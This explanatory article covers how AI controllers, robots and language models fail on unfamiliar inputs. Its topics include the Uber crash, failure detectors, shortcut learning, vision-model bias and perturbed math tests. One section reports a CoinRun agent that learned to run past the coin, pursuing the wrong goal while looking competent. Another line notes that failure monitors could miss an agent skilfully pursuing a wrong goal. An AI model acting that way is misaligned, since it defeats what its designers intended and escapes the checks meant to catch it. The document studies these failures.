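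The same article wrongly calculates that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 confident wrong answers for each correct one. It divides the hallucination rate, which is a share of the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, by the accuracy, which is a share of all questions. With the article's accuracy figure of 57%, the model would answer 86% of the remaining 43% wrongly, or 37% of all questions. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for each correct one.

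A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, since a model could reach zero by declining every question. How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is greater for a prescription than for a pub quiz. In a *Nature* article of April 2026, Kalai and his co-authors therefore propose "open rubric" tests, in which each question comes with the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9 points, only when it is above 90%. Such a test measures whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, which a single hallucination rate can't show.

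## Robots, vehicles and other controllers in unfamiliar situations

A controller turns observations into actions, such as the next movement of a robot arm or the steering and braking of a car. It has to act on every observation. A language model can output "I don't know", but the controller of a car traveling at 45 mph has no equivalent option, because the car keeps moving even if the controller leaves the steering and throttle unchanged.

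Each action also affects what the controller observes next, so a controller can move itself out of its training distribution even when nothing else in the world has changed. A car that steers slightly too far left then sees the road from a different angle, and its next action is less reliable if that angle was rare in training. Mislabeling one photograph, by contrast, doesn't change which photograph a classifier receives next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give this difference as a reason why tests designed for classifiers don't carry over to controllers.

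### How small errors compound

The simplest way to train a controller by imitation is behavioral cloning. A network learns to predict an expert's action from recordings of the expert at work, so it learns only about situations that the expert got into. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much this can cost. Let $H$ be the number of steps in the task and $\epsilon$ the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's in a situation the expert visits. If each step is worth at most 1 point, then, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the result,

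$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's expected score, $J(\hat{\pi})$ is the network's, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The square appears because there are $H$ chances to make a first mistake, and a mistake can spoil up to $H$ steps.

Suppose the error rate is 0.1% per step. The table shows the expected number of bad steps if the controller recovers immediately from every mistake, and if it never recovers from its first one.

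| Steps in the task | Recovers immediately | Never recovers | $\min\{H, \epsilon H^2\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 200 steps doubles the number of bad steps in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second.

In many tasks, a controller does better than this worst case if it has learned how to recover. A method called DAgger teaches recovery by letting the controller act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and retraining it on the answers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced DAgger, reports that the method outperformed earlier ones at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

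*How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) summarizes DAgger's guarantee with $\mu H$ in place of $H^2$, where $\mu$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. With $\mu = 5$, $H = 200$ steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit falls from 40 to 1. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, however, asking the expert does not help at all in the worst case. For example, if a car has already gone over a cliff, knowing what the expert would do next makes no difference.

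DAgger makes more situations familiar, but only those that the controller reaches during training. A worn motor or a new kind of obstacle can still put the controller in a situation it wasn't trained on.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

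The system used radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its label. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the previous positions.

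The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 meters away. The table shows how the system classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
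| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The pedestrian was walking across the road, but the system never predicted that she would cross it. Each time the system changed her label, it discarded the evidence of her sideways movement. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle".

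Unlike the cat-dog classifier, this system had an output for unknown objects, but the label "other" made it less cautious. It assigned such objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and did not consider them obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Recognizing that an object is unfamiliar is useful only if the rest of the system responds with more caution.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 meters away and needed about 27 meters to stop at the system's maximum permitted braking.

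Several design choices made the outcome worse. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the strongest permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the system would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

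The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down at her phone until about one second before impact. The contributing factors, according to the NTSB, were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and weak state oversight.

The crash is better evidence of what happens after a system fails to recognize something than of why it fails. The NTSB traces the wrong labels and predictions to a design that did not allow for jaywalkers, a gap in the designers' assumptions and not necessarily in the training data. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact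 and braked in time.

### Signals that something has changed

The system kept changing its label for the woman in front of the car, and a monitor could treat that inconsistency as a warning. Detectors for controllers can use such signals because they receive a sequence of observations and actions rather than a single input.

One approach is to learn how the world normally responds to actions. A dynamics model predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$, such as position and speed, from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The version that Mittag and colleagues tested uses several networks, each of which makes several random predictions $\hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$. The detection score is the smallest error among them:

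$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\rVert^2$$

The score is high only if none of the predictions came close to what happened. Ensemble disagreement instead measures how much the networks' predictions differ from one another:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m)} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\bar{s}_{t+1}$ is the average prediction of the $M$ networks. This formula doesn't include the actual next state. If an engine loses power in a familiar situation, the networks may all agree on the same wrong prediction, so disagreement stays low while the prediction error rises. Disagreement is more useful when the situation itself is unfamiliar.

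OOD-RL-Bench compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft uses three engines to land. The controller learned the task by reinforcement learning. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal flights. They then ran 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault at step 166 of flights lasting up to 500 steps.

They added sensor faults to recordings of normal flights but simulated engine and motion faults live, because those change where the craft goes next. They also compared each score during a fault with scores from the same moments of normal flights. Otherwise, a detector whose score rises over time looks good. One such detector had an average AUROC of 0.901 when its scores were compared with those from earlier moments, but only 0.539 when they were compared with those from the same moments.

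For six of the faults, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and how many steps passed before it raised an alarm. A delay of 334 steps means it never raised one.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Statistics of recent steps | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Engine control stuck on one action | Density of states | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements enlarged | Prediction error | 0.927 | 297 |
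| Movements enlarged gradually | Prediction error | 0.869 | 326 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 334 |

Late readings are hard to detect because each one is normal on its own. Small faults are also hard to detect. Prediction error had an AUROC of only 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal, compared with 0.927 when they were 120% larger.

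Averaged over all nine faults, prediction error had the highest AUROC (0.874) but also the longest delay, at 272 steps. Its alarm threshold was the highest score from a set of normal flights, so its scores could rise clearly without setting off an alarm. The detector based on statistics of recent steps, such as averages and trends, had an average AUROC of 0.839 and a delay of 49 steps. The second detector is probably the better choice for a craft that is about to land, despite its lower AUROC.

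A short delay can also mislead, because it is the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm, whatever caused that alarm. On the last fault in the table, the fastest detector raised an alarm after 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, so the alarm was no evidence of a fault. Mittag and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of their benchmark. It used one simulation and one controller, so it can't establish which detector is best in general.

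### Detecting failure in robots that learn from demonstrations

Robots that learn by imitation usually have recordings of successful demonstrations only. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats failure as a form of OOD input. Its system, FAIL-Detect, learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them.

Of the several scores compared, logpZO performed best overall. It uses a flow that turns the robot's observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise. The flow turns a new observation $O_t$ into a vector $Z$, and the score $\lVert Z \rVert^2$ is high when $Z is unusually long for such noise. Another score, random network distillation, trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The score is the copying error, which is low on data like the training data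 and tends to be higher elsewhere.

A third method, STAC, checks whether the robot's plans are consistent over time. Many robots plan a short series of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC samples many possible plans at each step and measures how much the overlapping parts have changed. Large changes may mean the robot is failing, but STAC can miss a robot that keeps repeating the same mistake, because its plans stay consistent.

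Xu and colleagues tested these methods on four simulated tasks, with and without moving the camera 10 centimeters partway through. They also tested them on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The unfamiliar conditions for the robot included a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a green towel when training had used only white and gray ones.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since a user would have to choose one score before knowing which would work best. STAC was too slow for the real robot because it sampled 256 plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

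Treating every unfamiliar run as a failure is a problem for robots designed for many tasks. *SAFE* (2025) studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. According to the paper, these models succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks like those in their training and 30% to 60% of new ones. An alarm on every new task would stop many runs that would have succeeded.

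*SAFE* instead trains a small network on the robot model's internal features, using both successful and failed runs. In one of the models, features from failed runs on different tasks fell in the same region, which suggests that some signs of failure don't depend on the task. The table shows AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones, averaged over four combinations of model and simulator. The detector had training runs for the "seen" tasks. The logpZO and nearest-neighbor versions here also had access to failed runs.

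| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| SAFE, scoring each step separately | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | 0.823 | 0.770 |

SAFE's advantage is small on seen tasks and about four percentage points on unseen ones. On one model's unseen tasks, however, a ten-sample version of STAC scored 0.853, against 0.845 for the better version of SAFE. The unseen tasks used the same simulators and kinds of robot as the seen ones, and the paper does not establish whether a detector trained on one robot would work on another.

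Neither project shows that an alarm will reliably come early enough to prevent harm. Xu and colleagues report that most detectors raised the alarm before an average successful run would have finished, which is a weak standard. In several of their examples, the alarm came as the object slipped from the gripper. The SAFE researchers marked by hand when each failed run went wrong and report that their detector could raise the alarm early, potentially before that moment. Such detectors could miss an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, since its movements may look normal.

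### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Both projects set their alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Suppose a robot completes 19 successful runs, the detector records the highest score in each, and the threshold is the highest of these 19 values. If the next successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of ranking first and causing a false alarm. This holds whatever the scores measure and however they are distributed.

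Using the highest score in each run matters because the detector checks each run many times. If each of 200 steps independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of successful runs would trigger at least one.

A fixed threshold can be too high for quiet parts of a task and too low for parts where scores normally rise, such as when a gripper closes. FAIL-Detect and SAFE therefore use a threshold that varies with the time $t$:

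$$\text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$, and $h_t$ is a margin. The method sets the margin so that a new successful run stays below the threshold from beginning to end with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Xu and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.05$.

The guarantee assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Runs on the same task under the same conditions may satisfy this assumption, but a run under unfamiliar conditions generally doesn't, so the guarantee can fail in the situations where people most want a detector.

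Xu and colleagues found that thresholds set on familiar runs worked well in simulation after the camera shift. On the real robot, most detectors did worse with these thresholds under unfamiliar starting conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone first had to run the robot in those conditions without a reliable detector. SAFE has a similar problem because it sets its thresholds on seen tasks and applies them to unseen ones.

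Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. As with image detectors, most alarms can be false if real failures are rare, so the guarantee doesn't mean that an alarm is right 95% of the time.

### Stopping, falling back and asking a person

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something better than continue. The SAFE paper suggests that a robot could stop, go back a step or ask for help. A robot folding a towel can usually stop with little harm, but the spacecraft in LunarLander falls if its engines are off. A car that stops on a railroad crossing or in the fast lane of a highway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

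Regulators allow for driving system failures with the idea of a minimal risk condition. A 2018 order by Arizona's governor, quoted by the NTSB, describes this as a reasonably safe state that a vehicle reaches after its driving system fails, such as a complete stop. The car might simply brake on a quiet street, but on a highway it might first have to reach the shoulder, which means changing lanes safely when its perception may be wrong.

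As with abstention, whether to act on an alarm depends on the cost of each error. Let $p$ be the probability that continuing leads to a failure, $C_{\text{fail}}$ the cost of that failure, and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of stopping. If stopping would prevent the failure, it is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}$$

If ruining the task is ten times as bad as interrupting it, the robot should stop once the probability of failure exceeds 10%. If stopping is half as bad as the failure, as it might be on a fast road, the threshold rises to 50%. The right response to the same alarm can therefore differ from place to place. Detection scores are not probabilities, so designers have to estimate the probability of failure from tests, which is difficult for situations they have never tested.

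Uber's one-second delay was a crude solution to this problem. Needless hard braking is dangerous, especially with traffic close behind, but the delay applied to real emergencies as well as false alarms. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and limited its tests to 25 mph. At the system's former maximum braking of 7 meters per second squared, a car needs about 29 meters to stop from 45 mph but only 9 meters from 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking at the lower speed. Slowing down is often a good first response to uncertainty because it is less disruptive than stopping and leaves more time to find out what is wrong.

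A separate, simpler system can also take over. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking in 20 variations of the Tempe crash. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber and Volvo had considered this braking incompatible with Uber's self-driving system because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The companies solved both problems after the crash. A backup like this helps most when it doesn't depend on the labels and predictions that the main system got wrong.

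Handing control to a person takes time. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. To alert her three seconds earlier, the system would have had to do so while it was still predicting that the object would stay out of the car's path.

The person also has to be paying attention, which becomes harder when the automation usually works. The operator was looking down towards the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one several months earlier. It later went back to two and added a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. A robot that has paused safely at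 a table can wait for a response, but a moving car has to request help while it can still stay safe without one.

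## How wrong extrapolation can look like competence

Some failures on unfamiliar inputs are harder to see than a robot dropping a towel, because the system moves smoothly or answers plausibly while following a pattern that held throughout training but no longer applies. The simplest example is a curve fitted to numbers.

### A curve continued in a straight line

Suppose a ReLU network learns $y = x^2$ from examples with $x$ between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$, the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2. A network that continues along that slope predicts $2x - 1$, so it falls short of the true value by

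$$x^2 - (2x - 1) = (x-1)^2$$

| $x$ | True value | Prediction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81% |

Someone who tested the network only at 1.2 might conclude that it had learned to square numbers. They couldn't discover the mistake from the training data. If the true function were $x^2$ up to 1 and $2x - 1$ beyond it, every training example would be the same, and the network's predictions above 1 would be exactly right.

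Real networks behave much like this. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, fitted straight lines to the predictions of ReLU networks outside the training range along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. Hein and colleagues' confidence theorem relies on ReLU networks eventually becoming linear, but these networks became linear almost immediately outside the training range.

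Xu and colleagues also proved a rate for very wide two-layer networks under idealized training. Let $v$ be a direction, $t$ the distance traveled along it and $h$ a further step. The slope over that step approaches a constant $\beta_v$:

$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \epsilon \quad \text{for } t = O(1/\epsilon)$$

In the table, the constant equals the slope at the edge of the data, but it doesn't have to, because it depends on the training data and the direction.

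In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered every direction from the origin, but much worse if one input never varied or some inputs were always negative. A two-layer network whose units squared their inputs did extrapolate a quadratic function well, but a four-layer version did not. Extrapolation succeeds when the network's built-in tendency happens to match the function, and you can't tell from the training data alone whether it does.

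### Why almost every new image lies outside the training data

"Outside the training range" has a clear meaning for a single number but not for an image. One common definition uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, a model extrapolates when its input falls outside the hull and interpolates otherwise.

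Nearly every prediction about an image is extrapolation by this definition, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. An input lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in at least one direction. Suppose an image has 3,072 independent pixel values, as many as a CIFAR picture. The chance that a given value is higher or lower than the same pixel's value in all 50,000 training images is 2 in 50,001, but the chance that at least one of the 3,072 is that extreme is about 12%. A direction can also be any weighted combination of pixels, and there are so many combinations that a new image will almost certainly be extreme in at least one.

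For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training examples exceeds roughly

$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

This is a result for the limit of many dimensions. As a rough guide, it gives about 11 trillion examples for $d = 100$.

Learned features don't avoid the problem. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected a few of the 512 features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did.

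An input can lie outside the hull and still be very close to it, however. If 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are joined to form a polygon, every other point on the circle lies outside the polygon, but by at most 0.000005. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the new inputs come from the training distribution, because most of the volume lies near the boundary.

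For the cat-dog classifier, a new photograph of a cat and a photograph of an airplane both lie outside the hull, so calling both "extrapolation" doesn't distinguish the picture it can handle from the one it can't. This weakens both the claim that neural networks work only because they interpolate and the claim that they fail once they extrapolate. Xu and colleagues instead use the word for inputs outside the region that the training distribution covers, which is closer to "out-of-distribution" and more useful for explaining errors.

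### Features that agree during training

Whether an answer is right also depends on which pattern the network continues. The network may rely on a shortcut, a feature that agrees with the right one on the training data but not everywhere. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A network could recognize the camels by the sand and make no mistakes on that collection.

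A small linear model shows why the sand can win. Let $a$ be 1 if a picture shows a camel and −1 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be 1 for sand and −1 for grass. In training, $a$ and $b$ are always equal. Sand fills most of the picture, so suppose the model receives it at twice the strength and computes

$$f = u\,a + v\,(2b)$$

Any weights with $u + 2v = 1$ give the right label for every training picture. Gradient descent with a squared loss, starting from weights of zero, raises $v$ twice as fast as $u$ and stops at $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.4$. Sand then accounts for 80% of the output. A camel on grass gets $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, which means "no camel", and an empty desert gets 0.6, which means "camel".

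Training on more pictures of camels in deserts would not change these weights. A test set from the same collection would not reveal the error either, because sand also predicts the labels there. But adding a single picture of a camel on grass to the training set would move the weights to $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, if training continued until the model fitted every picture.

### The agent that runs past the coin

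In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a shortcut instead of the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program generated many different levels, but the coin was always at the right end.

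Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its abilities on unfamiliar inputs but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's recorded behavior $\tau$. One explanation is that the agent is pursuing some goal $R$:

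$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each goal. The other is that it is following fixed rules without a goal, which gives a similar sum $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent scores poorly but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-seeking when the policy found the target wherever the target was. The probability was the same for a policy that always went to the target's old position, and 0.07 for one that got lost. Evidence that a system is pursuing a goal therefore doesn't show that the goal is the right one.

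The agent's success rate can mislead too, because an agent that just runs right will often run into the coin. In a follow-up, also called *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The follow-up suggests that the difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the standard agent would seem to have partly learned to seek the coin.

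Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the wrong goal the agent had learned was to head right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

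The agent ran past the coin much less often when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere. These levels play the same role as the picture of a camel on grass. The original levels varied, but not in the coin's position, and a designer has to know which feature matters before adding the right examples.

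### Counting the legs an animal usually has

Models that answer questions about images can rely on general knowledge instead of the image. A model that recognizes a dog can answer "four" without counting its legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by altering pictures of familiar things. They added a leg to 91 kinds of animal, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and an extra row to a chessboard, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

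Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their average accuracy on the test pictures, along with GPT-5's results from a later test.

| Task | Five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legs on animals | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 18.2% |
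| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 48.5% |

The five models scored 17.05% on average, but the illusion questions raise this figure. These questions have yes-or-no answers and include unaltered illusions, so guessing would score about 50%. Without them, the average is about 11%. About 76% of all the models' answers matched those Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or, in the grids, from the surrounding cells.

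A detector based on disagreement between repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, would miss most of these errors. When Vo and colleagues asked two of the models each question five times, the most common answer came up about 93% of the time. The models rated their confidence at 91% on average and were right 18% of the time.

The information was often available inside the model. In a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, a linear classifier trained on labeled examples could tell four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy from the output of the image network and 89% from the last layer of the language network. Yet the full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language network overrides what the image network detects. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also reached only about 66% accuracy at telling four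 plain rectangles from five, where there is no usual number.

One defense of the models is that the usual number is often the better guess. Suppose one animal in 10,000 has an extra leg, and a model reads the number of legs correctly 99% of the time. When it reads five legs on a dog, the chance that the dog has five is only about 1%. This defense works if the user wants to know about dogs in general, but not if they want to know what is in the picture. People counted the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

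If the models gave the usual number of legs only because it was the most likely answer, warning them to expect something unusual should help. Vo and colleagues showed two models examples of normal and five-legged animals, then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, which is consistent with this explanation. o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number, which fell from 97% to 13% of its answers, but it still rarely counted the legs correctly, and its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible, without such a warning, raised average accuracy across all the tasks by less than two percentage points.

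Two tests from 2026 found the same pattern. In one of them, *CounterCount*, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, while people's accuracy stayed near 100%. Most of the models' wrong answers were the usual count. The models were much more accurate than those in Vo and colleagues' test, but the pictures and models differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress. Letting the models reason, or warning them that counts might be unusual, made them rely more on the picture.

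*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) covers a wider range of questions. "Usual answer" in the table is the share of responses to altered pictures that matched what is normally true.

| Model and subject | Original pictures correct | Altered pictures correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, counting | 84.1% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
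| GPT-5, fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5, industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |

Prior knowledge doesn't always override what a picture shows, since GPT-5 did better on the altered pictures in the industry results. Both models date from 2025, so we can't tell from these results whether the strongest models of late 2026 make the same mistakes.

### Solving the problem that used to be there

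In the same way, a model can apply a familiar method to a mathematics problem because the problem looks familiar. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used collection of high-school competition problems, and made two new versions of each by changing a little of the text. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved with the original method, which no longer works on the hard version.

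One original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the second speaker is in the middle in only a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12. In 20 attempts it was right half the time, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

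The table shows accuracy for four of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The hard versions are more difficult for anyone, so the drop on them doesn't measure memorization. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 cases in which a model failed the hard version but solved an easier one. They estimate that memorized methods caused 40% of such errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since o1-mini failed 21.5% of the hard versions, memorized methods would explain its failures on at most about 9% of them. The estimates are rough because they are based on so few cases.

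The simple versions provide cleaner evidence because they can be solved by the same method as the originals. MetaMath-13B, an older model specialized in mathematics, solved 32% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 7% of their simple versions. For problems from the test set, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple versions, so its apparent skill on the training problems was mostly recall. The strongest models showed no comparable gap.

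According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the 2024 test GSM-Symbolic found that adding one seemingly relevant clause to a grade-school math problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made small changes to well-known logic puzzles and found that, more often than not, models kept using the reasoning for the original puzzle.

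*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) instead applied 13 transformations that changed the form of competition problems but not the mathematics. Accuracy fell much less for leading proprietary models than for open-weight ones, and two open-weight models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell to zero on some transformations. Some failures were refusals, which the paper attributes to models misclassifying the odd text as an attack. The result measures how far a model depends on normal-looking text, and is weaker evidence about whether it would detect that a method no longer applies.

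### When ordinary scores do carry over

These tests are designed to find failures, and there is substantial opposing evidence. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted test data. They rescaled both accuracies to spread out values near 0% and 100%, then fitted a straight line through the models. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

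| Familiar data | Shifted data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New pictures collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures with added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-performing region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New camera locations, pre-trained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

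The linear relationships between accuracy before and after the shift held for old methods such as nearest neighbors as well as for deep networks, and for models of different sizes and training times. If each model had relied on its own shortcuts, models with equal accuracy before the shift should have differed much more after it.

Most models lose accuracy under these shifts even when the line is tight, and the line mainly predicts which model will do better. The shifts change how pictures look or where they come from, but they aren't designed to make a shortcut conflict with the right feature. A shortcut that still works after the shift would leave the line intact.

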